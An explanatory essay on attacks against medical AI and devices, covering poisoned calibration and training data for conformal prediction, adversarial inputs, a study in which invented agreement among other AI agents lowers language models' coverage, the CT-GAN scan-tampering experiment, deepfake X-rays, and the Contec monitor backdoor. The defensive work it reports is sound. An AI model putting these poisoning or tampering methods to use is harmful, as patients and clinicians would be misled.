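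In the robust version, the server compares the summaries and excludes the participants whose summaries differ most from the others. This restored coverage to 90.1% on the sleep data and 90.0% on the pathology images. A dishonest participant can avoid exclusion by sending a summary similar to everyone else's, but such a summary hardly moves the threshold. But honest hospitals also differ, and one with unusual patients may look dishonest. The guarantee loosens as the honest participants become more varied or have fewer patients, although coverage stayed between 88.7% and 91.3% in experiments with more and less varied participants.

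The method requires honest participants to outnumber dishonest ones and the server to know how many cases each participant really has. A hospital consortium could probably verify these counts, but an honest majority is harder to be sure of because participants may not be independent. If most of the hospitals hire the same company to label their recordings, one dishonest company can corrupt the majority.

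### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons only the training data cannot invalidate the coverage guarantee. As Scholten and Günnemann explain, training ends before calibration begins, so the calibration scores reflect the poisoning's effect on the model. If the model has become worse, its scores rise and so does the threshold. The exception is an attacker who knows which cases are in the calibration set and can make the model behave differently on them than on new cases.

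Users rely on the size of the answer set as well as on coverage. A doctor may treat a set with one diagnosis as a sign that the model is confident and a set with four as a reason to look again. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that poisoning 2% of the training data shrank the answer sets of chosen CIFAR-10 images by about half. With the simplest score, the average set for these images fell from two labels to about one. Overall coverage stayed close to that of a clean model, so a developer who checked only coverage would have missed the attack.

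Three defences developed by other researchers gave partial protection, without a guarantee, in tests by Li and colleagues, who nevertheless call existing defences ineffective. With the simplest score, the prediction sets shrank by 46% without a defence and by 34% to 39% with one of the three. With a score designed to withstand altered inputs, they shrank by 49% without a defence and by 24% to 38% with one.

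Scholten and Günnemann offer a guarantee against poisoned training data, but only for very small amounts. They train 100 models on separate portions of the data and combine the outputs by voting. If an attacker has poisoned up to four training images, the attacker provably cannot remove any label from just over 34% of the prediction sets. The attack by Li and colleagues poisons 2% of the training data, which would be about 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

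### Altered live inputs

An untampered calibration set does not protect against input tampering, because the theorem requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and a case that an attacker has altered to mislead the model is not. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic, states that coverage under attack is the share of altered cases whose true answer still scores at or below the threshold, and that in the extreme case it falls to zero. More calibration data would not help, because it would only locate the same threshold more precisely.

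Most certified defences limit how far the attacker can move an input. A common technique is randomised smoothing, in which the system adds random noise to an image many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the results. Two images that are close together produce largely the same noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much. Suppose a label has an average probability p on the image received, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the attacker has moved the image by a distance of at most r. The label's average probability on the original image was then at most:

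Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The system includes a label in its set if this upper limit is high enough, so a label that belonged in the original set stays in.

With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, a label that scores 10% could have scored up to 22% on the original image. That limit rises to 39% at r = 0.25 and 76% at r = 0.5, so the system can rule out fewer labels as the permitted distance grows. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the problem with a tighter formula that uses the whole distribution of noisy scores. In their tests at r = 0.125, coverage stayed above its target on images altered within that distance.

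Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to them. If the changes are spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.125 changes each value by about 0.0023, roughly half a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Nobody would notice such a change, but it can still mislead a model. Protection against it is therefore worth having, though it only covers attackers who keep the total change very small.

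Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report that it needed 2,000 runs of the model per image to certify single answers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and that it certified only 70% of the images at a distance of 0.14. They propose a test that takes one run once the system has chosen its answer. This test certified 56% of the images. Its guarantee is also weaker, since it limits only the average share of inputs (here to 5%) that the system approves even though an alteration has changed the answer. The limit comes from a conformal procedure, so this test also depends on an unmanipulated calibration set.

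*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) takes another approach, in which the developer attacks each calibration image at a chosen strength and then calibrates as usual. If live attacks have the same strength, the calibration and live cases are exchangeable again and the guarantee holds. If live attacks are stronger, coverage falls below the target, and if they are weaker, the prediction sets are larger than necessary.

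Qian and Xing acknowledge that exact 90% coverage is impossible because a developer does not know how strong a future attack will be, so they aim to keep coverage within a band around 90%. In their experiments, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of attack strengths around the one they had calibrated for. Calibrating for a stronger attack moves this range of strengths upwards. Their theory predicts that the width of the range stays the same, but it grew somewhat in the experiments.

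They also tried RSCP, an earlier smoothing method, on another collection of small images. In preliminary trials, it lost its coverage when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps. This is consistent with the mathematics of smoothing, because RSCP's guarantee covers only changes up to the total distance it was set for. If every value in such an image changes by 8 steps, the total distance is about 1.7, nearly fourteen times the 0.125 in the example above.

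A defence can also assume that the attacker will use an attack from a known list. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) calibrates against several known attacks on medical images and uses the highest of the resulting thresholds. This is a sensible precaution when the assumption holds, but a new attack may raise the scores further than any on the list, and the highest threshold would then be too low.

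### Messages from other agents

An attacker may be able to lower coverage without altering the input. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) studied language models that answer multiple-choice questions after reading other AI agents' answers. They calibrated the models on questions the models answered alone, then asked questions of the same kind alongside an invented conversation between the other agents. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the other agents all gave the same wrong answer. It rose to about 94% when they disagreed among themselves or all gave the right answer.

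The questions came from the same source throughout, and the calibration data were clean. Only the probability that the models gave to the correct answer changed. Weighted conformal prediction, a standard repair, does not fix this. It gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new ones, but if each question is equally common in calibration and in use, every case gets the same weight and the threshold does not change.

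Coverage fell by more than the average, from 87% to 47%, on questions where a model was unsure but its set usually still contained the right answer. An attacker can look for such questions without knowing the right answers. When Hu and Su attacked only the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell from 90% to 86%. An operator who monitored overall coverage might mistake that drop for ordinary variation.

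The main experiments used four open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage stayed at 90% for Google's Gemma but fell to 61% for Alibaba's Qwen. Size did not obviously help, since coverage for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters fell to 63%. Hu and Su invented the conversations and did not attack a working multi-agent product, so their experiments show that coverage can fail in this way, but not how often it would.

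Calibrating the models under the same pressure restored coverage to 90%, and the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Hu and Su do not consider this a practical defence, because the developer would need to know which questions an attacker will choose. A developer could calibrate for pressure on every question and accept the larger sets, but that would protect only against the kind of pressure the developer anticipated.

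### Justifying the limit

There is some case for developers simply using a robust version. Robust versions assume a limit on what an adversary changes, but ordinary conformal prediction assumes the adversary changes nothing. It is easier to believe that at most 50 scores are false than that none are. The certified methods also kept their coverage in tests where the attacker stayed within the limit.

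But each method assumes its own limit on the adversary, which may be a number of false calibration cases, an honest majority, a distance, an attack strength or a list of attacks. The developer supplies this limit, and the theorem assumes it holds. The chance that a set misses the true answer can be split in the same way as the chance of harm. It is at most 10% plus the chance that the adversary exceeds the limit, and estimating the second part requires a judgement about people.

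An audit can support that judgement for calibration data. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the 999 cases at random, compares each with the original patient records and finds no false ones. If nine or more of the 999 were false, she would have had less than a 5% chance of missing them all. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most eight are false, and the manufacturer can use the 908th smallest score to guarantee 90% coverage. This enlarges the prediction sets much less than allowing for 50 false cases would.

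The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a false record and that nobody can alter the files after learning which cases she has picked. Neither assumption can be taken for granted, as the last-minute changes to the study folders at CCIC Huatongwei showed.

Live inputs cannot be audited in the same way. Even if a random sample shows that nobody altered last month's scans, an attacker can begin tomorrow. The developer has to argue from what attackers are able to do. This argument can work if attackers face physical limits, for instance if they can stick a label on a road sign but cannot reach the car's camera. It is much weaker for an intruder who can edit files on a hospital network. That intruder can change a scan by a distance of 0.125, which the certificate covers, but can also replace it with another patient's, and has no reason to prefer the smaller change.

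## Hospital scans altered between scanner and radiologist

An intruder on a hospital network can also change a small part of a scan. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used AI to add signs of lung cancer to some CT scans and remove them from others, then tested whether three radiologists and a cancer-screening program would notice. The added cancers deceived them almost every time, and the removals about nine times in ten. In a separate test, the researchers intercepted scans on a hospital's network with the hospital's permission.

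A CT scanner takes X-ray images of many thin slices of the body, which together form a three-dimensional picture. It sends them to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network and central server that store scans and deliver them to the doctors who read them. A scan passes through several computers before a radiologist opens it. Any accuracy figure for the radiologist, or for an AI that reads scans, assumes that the file still shows what the scanner recorded.

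### The 2019 experiment

The radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. The screening program had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer in 2017. The radiologists and the program each read 80 scans from a public research collection, and the radiologists did not know that some had been altered. The researchers had added cancers to 30 cancer-free scans, removed cancers from 30 others, and left 20 unaltered, ten with cancer and ten without.

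| Scans | Radiologists' readings that were right about the patient | AI readings that were right about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 genuine, no cancer | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 genuine, with cancer | 29 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| 30 with cancer added | 1 of 90 | 0 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 9 of 90 | 4 of 30 |

These counts differ slightly from the paper's summary, which gives the radiologists' error rate on removals as 94% (the counts give 90%) and describes the AI as wrong about every altered patient, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, which was some noise near one of the removals. The radiologists thought that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and all of them needed follow-up.

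Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. They report two sets of results for this round. In one, the alterations still caused a misdiagnosis in 60% of readings with added cancers (9 of 15) and 87% of those with removed cancers (13 of 15). In the other, the figures are 70% and 90%. In both, the warning helped with added cancers but made little difference to removals.

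The radiologists also had to point out where the researchers had tampered. Between them they recognised 2 of 30 removals and wrongly reported removals in five other places. Removals are hard to spot because they leave only normal-looking lung to examine. The radiologists did somewhat better with added cancers, and one noticed a pattern that revealed several of them. The same radiologist later identified all ten fakes of a cruder type, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

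### An accurate reading of the wrong image

On genuine scans, the three radiologists had a combined sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 100%. On altered scans, measured against the patients' real condition, their sensitivity was 10% and their specificity 1%. Measured against what the altered images showed, however, the same radiologists were right in 89 of 90 readings of scans with an added cancer and 81 of 90 readings of scans with a removed one.

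More accurate scan readers would not solve the problem. The radiologists did slightly better than the AI, which Mirsky and colleagues attribute mainly to human error, such as overlooking a nodule. A radiologist who overlooks an added tumour reaches the correct diagnosis by accident. The AI found every added tumour and misdiagnosed all 30 patients.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, distinguishes two ways AI can mislead radiology. A model can misread a real image, or the image itself can be synthetic. A diagnostic accuracy study measures how often readers misread real images. It does not measure the risk from synthetic ones, because the people running the study supply images they know to be real.

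The effect on average accuracy can be very small. If t is the share of cancer patients whose scans someone has altered to hide the cancer, then:

sensitivity in use = (1 − t) × sensitivity on genuine scans + t × sensitivity on altered scans

Suppose a reader has 95% sensitivity on genuine scans and 10% on altered ones. If an intruder alters the scans of one cancer patient in a hundred, overall sensitivity falls only to 94.15%, although it is 10% for the patients the intruder chose. A hospital would need about 2,600 confirmed cancers for that 0.85-point drop to be twice the standard error.

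An audit might miss the drop even with enough cases, because it depends on knowing which patients had cancer. If someone removes a tumour from a scan, the patient receives a clear report. If she returns with symptoms a year later, an auditor who opens the old scan will see healthy lung and may reasonably conclude that the tumour grew afterwards. Added tumours are more likely to be discovered, because a biopsy finds no cancer. But the hospital would probably record a false alarm by the radiologist, or a biopsy that missed the tumour, before anyone suspected the scan file.

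### How far the results generalise

Three radiologists is a small sample. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But this agreement shows only that the images looked the same to these three, not that they would look the same to most radiologists. If the three were a random sample of the profession, the zero-failure binomial bound would support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the added cancers would deceive at least 37% of radiologists this consistently, which would still be a serious problem.

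The setting was also artificial. Three-quarters of the scans in the first round were altered, and the readers were looking only for lung nodules more than 3 millimetres across. In ordinary practice, a radiologist may have a patient's earlier scans for comparison and would question why a large tumour had vanished without treatment, but this check isn't possible with a first scan.

The interception test took place at one hospital, so it cannot show how common the weakness was. But the company that supplied the hospital's PACS software had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, and it told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt scans in transit because "it is not common practice". The researchers also counted 842 PACS servers reachable from the internet. An outsider could not necessarily have altered anything on them, but few hospitals have a good reason to expose an image archive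 to the internet.

### Whether anyone can spot a synthetic image

Later studies tested more doctors but mostly showed them images generated entirely by AI, whereas the 2019 scans were genuine apart from a small region. A fully synthetic image has more places where a doctor could notice a mistake, so these results may overstate how well doctors detect tampering.

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Before they knew the study's purpose, only 41% of the radiologists noticed that some images were AI-generated. Once they knew, they distinguished real X-rays from ones made with ChatGPT with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and were unrelated to years of experience. The synthetic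 images tended to have overly smooth bones and very symmetrical lungs.

The radiologists diagnosed what the images showed with about 92% accuracy for both real and fake images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a summary in an urgent care journal. Readers in the 2019 study also interpreted false images as competently as real ones.

A British study with many more readers found a similar detection rate. Its 182 radiologists correctly identified 75% of the synthetic images and 83% of the real ones, according to *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. CT images seemed harder to classify than X-rays (70% correct against 91%), but the study used only 30 images and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 24% of the radiologists recognised the most convincing fake, a head CT scan.

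Images from newer generators are harder to detect. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists judged X-rays produced by recent general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google. The radiologists knew they were looking for synthetic images but identified only 45.0% of them. They identified 56.1% of the images made from a text description alone and 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. The second group is closer to tampering because much of each image comes from a real patient's X-ray.

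In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025), gastroenterologists recognised nearly all the images from an older type of model as AI-generated, but mistook more than three-quarters of those from a newer type for real or lightly modified photographs. A detection rate measured on one generator therefore does not reliably predict the rate for another, and an intruder can choose which generator to use.

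Asking radiologists to flag suspicious images would also produce many false alarms. In the study by Wang and colleagues, radiologists called 7.6% of real X-rays synthetic. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays and one is fake. At the study's rates, a radiologist would wrongly flag about 760 real ones and have a 34% chance of flagging the fake if it was based on a real X-ray. Investigating 760 images to find one fake would be impractical, and staff would soon ignore the flags.

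General-purpose AI models did not do much better. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reports how four models did on the ChatGPT images from the RSNA study. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had generated the images, was 85.1% accurate, GPT-5 was 82.5% accurate, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 56.5% accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on chest X-rays from a different generator. All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be better at detecting fakes, but image generators have also improved.

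Programs designed to detect tampering may be more promising. In 2019 most of these had been developed for ordinary photographs, and Mirsky and colleagues found that one of them did not work on their altered CT scans without adaptation. The calculation that produces a CT image changes the noise pattern such programs look for.

### Encryption and signatures

Within months, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) summarised the study's results in *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing for the health sector dated 11 July, and identified the lack of encryption as a major weakness. The briefing described the software as tampering with scanning equipment, which is slightly misleading. The scanners worked normally and the software altered the scans afterwards, so even a thorough test of the scanner would have found nothing wrong.

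HHS advised hospitals to encrypt scans in transit and in storage, to keep servers and workstations up to date, and to limit their exposure to the internet. Encryption in transit stops someone on the network from reading a scan or changing it unnoticed, but it does not protect the scan from someone who already controls the server or a workstation that can edit it. HHS also noted that many hospitals had old equipment that could not support encryption.

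A digital signature protects the scan for longer. The scanner uses a secret key to compute a short code from the image file, and attaches the code to the file. Viewing software checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one pixel since the scanner signed the file. Unlike a radiologist looking for overly smooth bones, the check works however realistic the alteration is, and it should almost never reject an unaltered file.

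Mirsky and colleagues considered signatures the best way to detect tampering. They also described a criminal who alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. If the scans were unsigned, the hospital would have to distrust its whole archive, much as the FDA distrusts every study from Mid-Link. Signatures would let it check every file automatically and set aside the ones that failed.

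In 2019, the standard file format for medical images already supported signatures, and some PACS suppliers offered them, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any hospital system use them. They also found no products that used digital watermarks, hidden signals that break when someone edits an image, possibly because watermarks add noise that could interfere with diagnosis. Seven years later, the RSNA study still recommended watermarks and automatic signatures at the moment of capture. This suggests that signing had not become routine, though a recommendation doesn't show how many hospitals sign their scans.

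Hospital staff sometimes have good reasons to change a signed file, such as correcting a misspelt name, and a signature that covers the name will then fail. The viewing software also has to verify every signature and warn the radiologist when one is missing, so HHS told administrators to confirm that their viewers did this. A signature shows only that a file has not changed since it was signed, so a false image can carry a valid signature if someone has tampered with the scanner or stolen its key.

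### The imaging-software recalls of 2026

Several recalls in 2026 concerned software that stores or displays scans. Under US device law, a recall can mean correcting a product or removing it, and hospitals generally kept using these products while they waited for a repair. The security recalls were all Class 2, the middle of three classes, which covers products that could cause temporary harm or have a remote chance of causing serious harm.

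GE HealthCare wrote to customers on 30 January about its Centricity Universal Viewer, which displays mammograms and other images. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0* (2026), the software could expose users' login details on a workstation, which an unauthorised person could then use to disrupt the system or manipulate data. The FDA attributed the flaw to software design. GE told hospitals to tighten workstation security and manage logins through a central directory until it could correct the software, which it would do at no charge.

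That record covers only 40 units. Iversen (2026) reports in *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall* that the same recall has another entry for newer versions, covering 1,568 units. GE told Iversen that it had received no reports of unauthorised access to patient data, and that an intruder would need physical access to the workstation. The need for physical access makes a remote attack much less likely, but many people in a hospital pass close to workstations.

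In March, GE began a second recall, of 24 Revolution Apex CT systems in the United States. The flaw was in how some of them handled logins to an image-processing server, according to Iversen's *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability* (2026), which draws on the FDA's listing. GE planned to switch off the affected login method until it could install an update. It again reported no injuries and no unauthorised access to patient data.

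A third security recall, of Intelerad Medical Systems' IntelePACS software, is less well documented. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, reports that a flaw could let an attacker take over an administrator's session, modify or delete patients' studies, and lock out legitimate users. Intelerad was telling hospitals to restrict access while it developed a patch. Yesil gives no recall number or count of affected systems.

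These flaws are evidence that someone could have altered scans, and GE's statements are some evidence that nobody did through its products. The statements would be more reassuring if hospitals could reliably detect alterations. Using a stolen password may leave a trace in a login record, but an altered scan looks like any other if it has no digital signature.

A radiologist can also see the wrong patient's scan without an attacker. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare* (2026) covers another version of the Centricity viewer, which GE began recalling on 16 January. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1475-2026* explains that the patient details on the screen might not match the images under certain workflows. Signatures on the image files might not have caught this, since the viewer could display a genuine, unchanged file under the wrong name, so hospitals need to check the display as well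 as the file.

### Recommendations from radiologists

*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025) gives joint security recommendations from the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) and the American College of Radiology (ACR). The recommendations replace a 2019 document on the privacy and security of electronic medical information. Four of the paper's authors presented them at SIIM's annual meeting in 2026.

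AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* lists the main measures hospitals should take: control who can enter equipment rooms, encrypt and back up data, use firewalls, install security updates promptly, disable unneeded connections, and set up teams to respond to attacks. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* adds regular drills and staff training, which it describes as central because most successful attacks exploit human behaviour.

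Most of the measures in these summaries would make tampering harder, because an intruder has to get in before altering a scan. But the measures are designed to keep intruders out and to get a department working again after an attack, and none of them would enable a radiologist to detect that a particular scan had changed. Mirsky and colleagues complained in 2019 that health-care security policies mostly protected the privacy of data and neglected its integrity, and the complaint still seems fair.

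AI makes it harder to decide what counts as an unaltered scan. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), Healthcare in Europe's report on the SIIM meeting, includes a warning from co-author Reza Forghani that AI systems can affect how a scanner reconstructs an image and can add or remove artefacts. If the scanner signs the image after that step, the signature will also protect any artefacts the AI added. If it signs the raw measurements instead, the hospital can later reconstruct the image and compare the two versions, but the hospital has to keep far more data.

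At the same meeting, Po-Hao Chen, who chairs SIIM's security committee, said that there were no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments. Chen also said that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to verify without data. For health care as a whole, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in the United States in 2025. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves because they want payment. Someone who alters a scan to harm a patient or defraud an insurer wants to avoid detection, so even a complete count of reported attacks would be a poor guide to how often scans are altered.

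## The Contec patient monitor and its hidden network function

An intruder who replaces the software in a bedside monitor could change every reading it shows, whereas altering a scan changes only what a doctor sees of one patient on one day. The best-documented case where this was possible is the CMS8000, a monitor from the Chinese company Contec Medical Systems. Hospitals, clinics and some patients at home use it to track heart rhythm, heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing, and it sounds an alarm when a reading is abnormal.

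The FDA cleared the CMS8000 for sale in June 2011 as substantially equivalent to an existing monitor. According to the evidence summary in the clearance, a copy of which is hosted by the consultancy Innolitics, Contec tested the blood-oxygen and blood-pressure readings clinically and ran bench tests against standards for electrical safety, electromagnetic interference and cardiac monitor performance. The summary lists no security tests.

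### The warning of 30 January 2025

On 30 January 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published warnings about the monitor. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) listed three problems. An unauthorised person might control the monitor remotely or stop it working properly. The software contained a backdoor, a hidden function that could let someone bypass the device's access controls. Once connected to the internet, the monitor began collecting patients' data and sending them outside the hospital or home.

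An outside researcher had reported a flaw and some unusual network traffic to CISA. According to CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), all three firmware versions the agency examined contained the same function, which could fetch files from a fixed internet address and run them without checking their origin. The address belonged to a university, and CISA found no link between it and any device manufacturer or medical facility.

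CISA then connected a monitor to a simulated network and set it up with a fictional patient. As soon as the monitor started up, it sent the patient's details and sensor readings to the simulated address. The test shows that the monitor would send data to whoever held the address, but not that the university had collected any. CISA saw monitors trying to reach the real address but did not see any exchange with it.

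CISA's main concern for patients was that staff might respond wrongly to the vital signs on a malfunctioning monitor. The FDA told staff to look for differences between the displayed readings and the patient's physical state. This check would probably catch a healthy pulse displayed for someone who had collapsed, but not a blood-oxygen reading a few points too high.

The FDA said it knew of no cybersecurity incidents, injuries or deaths related to the flaws. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the FDA was to hear of an incident. If it heard of half of all compromises, each independently of the others, the absence of reports would rule out more than four compromises with 95% confidence. If it heard of only one in a hundred, the absence of reports could not rule out almost 300 at the same confidence level. The true share is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. The function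 CISA found keeps no record of the files it overwrites, and a hospital that saw a wrong reading would probably suspect a loose sensor first.

### Backdoor or insecure design

CISA considered it very unlikely that the function was an ordinary update mechanism. A normal update arrives as a package with a version number, and the device checks that the package is genuine before installing it. The CMS8000's function used neither a versioned package nor this check, so a hospital could not know what software its monitors were running. CISA also found it odd that the firmware used a numerical address instead of a registered domain name, which would formally tie the server to its owner. If the function was a backdoor, the numerical address gave whoever was responsible some deniability.

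Claroty, a security company that had studied the monitor for years, disagreed. Its report, *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, concluded that this was "most likely not a hidden backdoor" but a very insecure design. The main evidence was that Contec's manuals printed the address and told hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring server, which collects readings from many bedsides. If a hospital followed the instructions, the monitor's data and update requests would stay inside the building. But Contec had chosen a public internet address that belongs to someone else, instead of one reserved for private networks. If a hospital set up its network differently, the monitor would try to contact the university.

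Claroty's researchers could start the update process only by hand at the monitor. They also found no server at the university's IP address that could have supplied the files.

The printed address is strong evidence against concealment and explains the bare number that CISA found suspicious, but it is weaker evidence about motive. Claroty wrote that the printed address demonstrated a lack of malicious intent, a stronger claim than its own "most likely", and SecurityWeek left the qualification out of its headline, *Contec Patient Monitors Not Malicious, but Still Pose Big Risk to Healthcare*. A manufacturer could publish an address and still intend to misuse it, though that seems unlikely if it wanted to keep the misuse secret. Contec might have settled the matter by explaining where the address came from, but it did not respond to The Record's request for comment, according to *FDA, CISA warn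 of backdoor in popular patient monitor*.

In its revised technical advisory of 25 February, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, CISA explains that the function runs when someone tries to update the monitor from its menu. That fits Claroty's account better than it fits the fact sheet's claim that the function was probably not for updates. But CISA kept the label "backdoor", and it gave a second, similar function reported by Claroty the same classification of "hidden functionality". The disagreement is partly about the word "backdoor". Hospitals could read the address in the manual, but they would not learn from its instructions for setting up a server that the monitor accepted unchecked software from that server.

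### Why the readings are at risk either way

CISA and Claroty agreed that the monitor could accept software without verifying its source. At a conference in 2022, Claroty's researchers demonstrated an attack on a CMS8000 that included faking a patient's vital signs. The attack did not require Contec's cooperation or ill will. The monitor's software turns each sensor's signal into the number on the screen, so accuracy tests of the original software cannot establish the accuracy of readings that somebody else's software produces.

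Intent affects the chance of compromise, because a company that planted the function deliberately presumably planned to use it. Claroty therefore reasonably argued that intent should influence how urgently hospitals act. But other people can exploit the same weakness even if the design was innocent, and Claroty still wanted hospitals to prioritize the repair.

The argument about the backdoor also drew attention away from a flaw that CISA rated as more severe. This flaw, a common type of programming error in some versions of the firmware, scored 9.3 out of 10, while the disputed function scored 7.7. Nobody suggested that Contec had introduced the error on purpose, but it could let an attacker run software on the monitor remotely, without anyone at the bedside doing anything.

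Both agencies warned that an attacker might exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at the same time. If someone altered all of a hospital's CMS8000s in the same way, a nurse who doubted a reading on one could not reliably check it on another, because the second would be wrong whenever the first was. Taking the pulse by hand or using another manufacturer's monitor would be a much better check.

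### Disconnection and the July 2025 patch

Contec had sent CISA two draft patches before the warning, in November and December 2024. The second left the network connection off when the monitor started, but the disputed function was still in the software and would have switched the connection back on, so there was no working patch on 30 January. The FDA advised hospitals to unplug the network cable, turn off any wireless connection and use the monitor only at the bedside. It advised hospitals that relied on watching patients from another room to stop using the monitor.

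Five months later, Contec released a patch that removes all networking from the monitor, and the FDA updated its warning on 2 July. Once the patch is installed, staff can read vital signs only when they are with the patient. The effect is similar to unplugging the network cable, except that plugging it back in does not restore networking.

Removing the network connection is a crude repair, but it simplifies the safety argument because the manufacturer no longer has to estimate how likely an intruder is to get in through it. Someone standing at the monitor could still tamper with it.

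The patch also removes central monitoring, which protected patients. In a ward with a central station, one nurse can watch many patients and notice when someone's breathing slows in a room with no staff in it. Evidence that a ward responds quickly to emergencies with central monitoring does not apply to a ward without it, even if each monitor is as accurate as before. A hospital could therefore eliminate the network risk and still have more late responses. The FDA avoids this problem by advising hospitals that need remote monitoring to find a different device, but that costs money and takes time.

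The accuracy evidence also needs review, because Contec tested the software before it was patched. Removing the network functions probably doesn't affect the measurements, but repeating the accuracy tests would show whether it does.

The FDA told patients, caregivers and clinicians not to install the patch themselves because the work requires specialist skills. Hospital technical staff had to contact Contec to get the patch. A small clinic without such staff would have to keep the monitor's network cable unplugged.

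### Wireless and relabelled units

The FDA had authorised the CMS8000 only with a wired connection, but it learned that some units might be available with Wi-Fi or cellular connections. A hospital using one of these would have a different device from the one the FDA reviewed. Even without an attacker, this would violate the third condition of a statistical guarantee, that the deployed system matches the tested one. Unplugging the cable also does not disconnect a monitor with a cellular link, so the FDA advised staff to stop using the monitor if they couldn't turn off its wireless connection.

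Hospitals could also own the monitor without knowing it. Epsimed, a reseller in Miami, sold the CMS8000 under its own name as the MN-120, so someone searching an equipment register for "Contec" would miss it. CISA warned that other resellers might relabel the monitor too. The FDA asks hospitals to identify affected devices by a standard code on the label, but lists no code for the MN-120.

CISA published an earlier advisory, also titled *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, on 1 September 2022. A hospital that bought the monitor under another name might not have connected that warning with its equipment either.

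### The FDA's inspection of Contec

Contec's own recall of the CMS8000 was in Class 2, the middle category, and RegDataLab's *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* dates it to 10 April 2025. Two months later, an FDA investigator spent four days at the company's plant in Qinhuangdao. The FDA's resulting warning letter of 2 October, *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025), describes failures in testing and record-keeping that go well beyond the disputed function.

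Contec's software test plans did not set acceptance criteria. Without them, a tester can look at the results and then choose a standard the device meets. A count of failures might still support a binomial bound if the trials were sound, but a verdict of "pass" would mean little. The security report on one of Contec's ultrasound systems also left out tests the plan required. For the CMS8000, the FDA found that Contec had not properly followed its own procedure for managing software risks.

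The company closed one of its corrective actions on 18 March 2025 without recording that it had finished a promised cybersecurity plan. The plan's first version took effect on 5 June, four days before the inspection.

The letter also makes the absence of known injuries less reassuring, because a manufacturer's complaint file is one of the main ways a regulator learns of harm, and Contec's was incomplete. The company had not logged several complaints from online shopping sites or one from the Canadian regulator, and had not assessed whether to report them to the FDA. The FDA did not link any of these complaints to tampering.

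Hospitals may not have had clear instructions either. Contec had not checked whether customers understood what the recall required, and its letter to them included a paragraph that was missing from the copy it gave the FDA. The FDA did not disclose what the paragraph contained. It announced that it was taking steps to refuse entry to all of Contec's devices until the company corrected the violations, which would not affect monitors already in use.

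### Action by Florida and Texas

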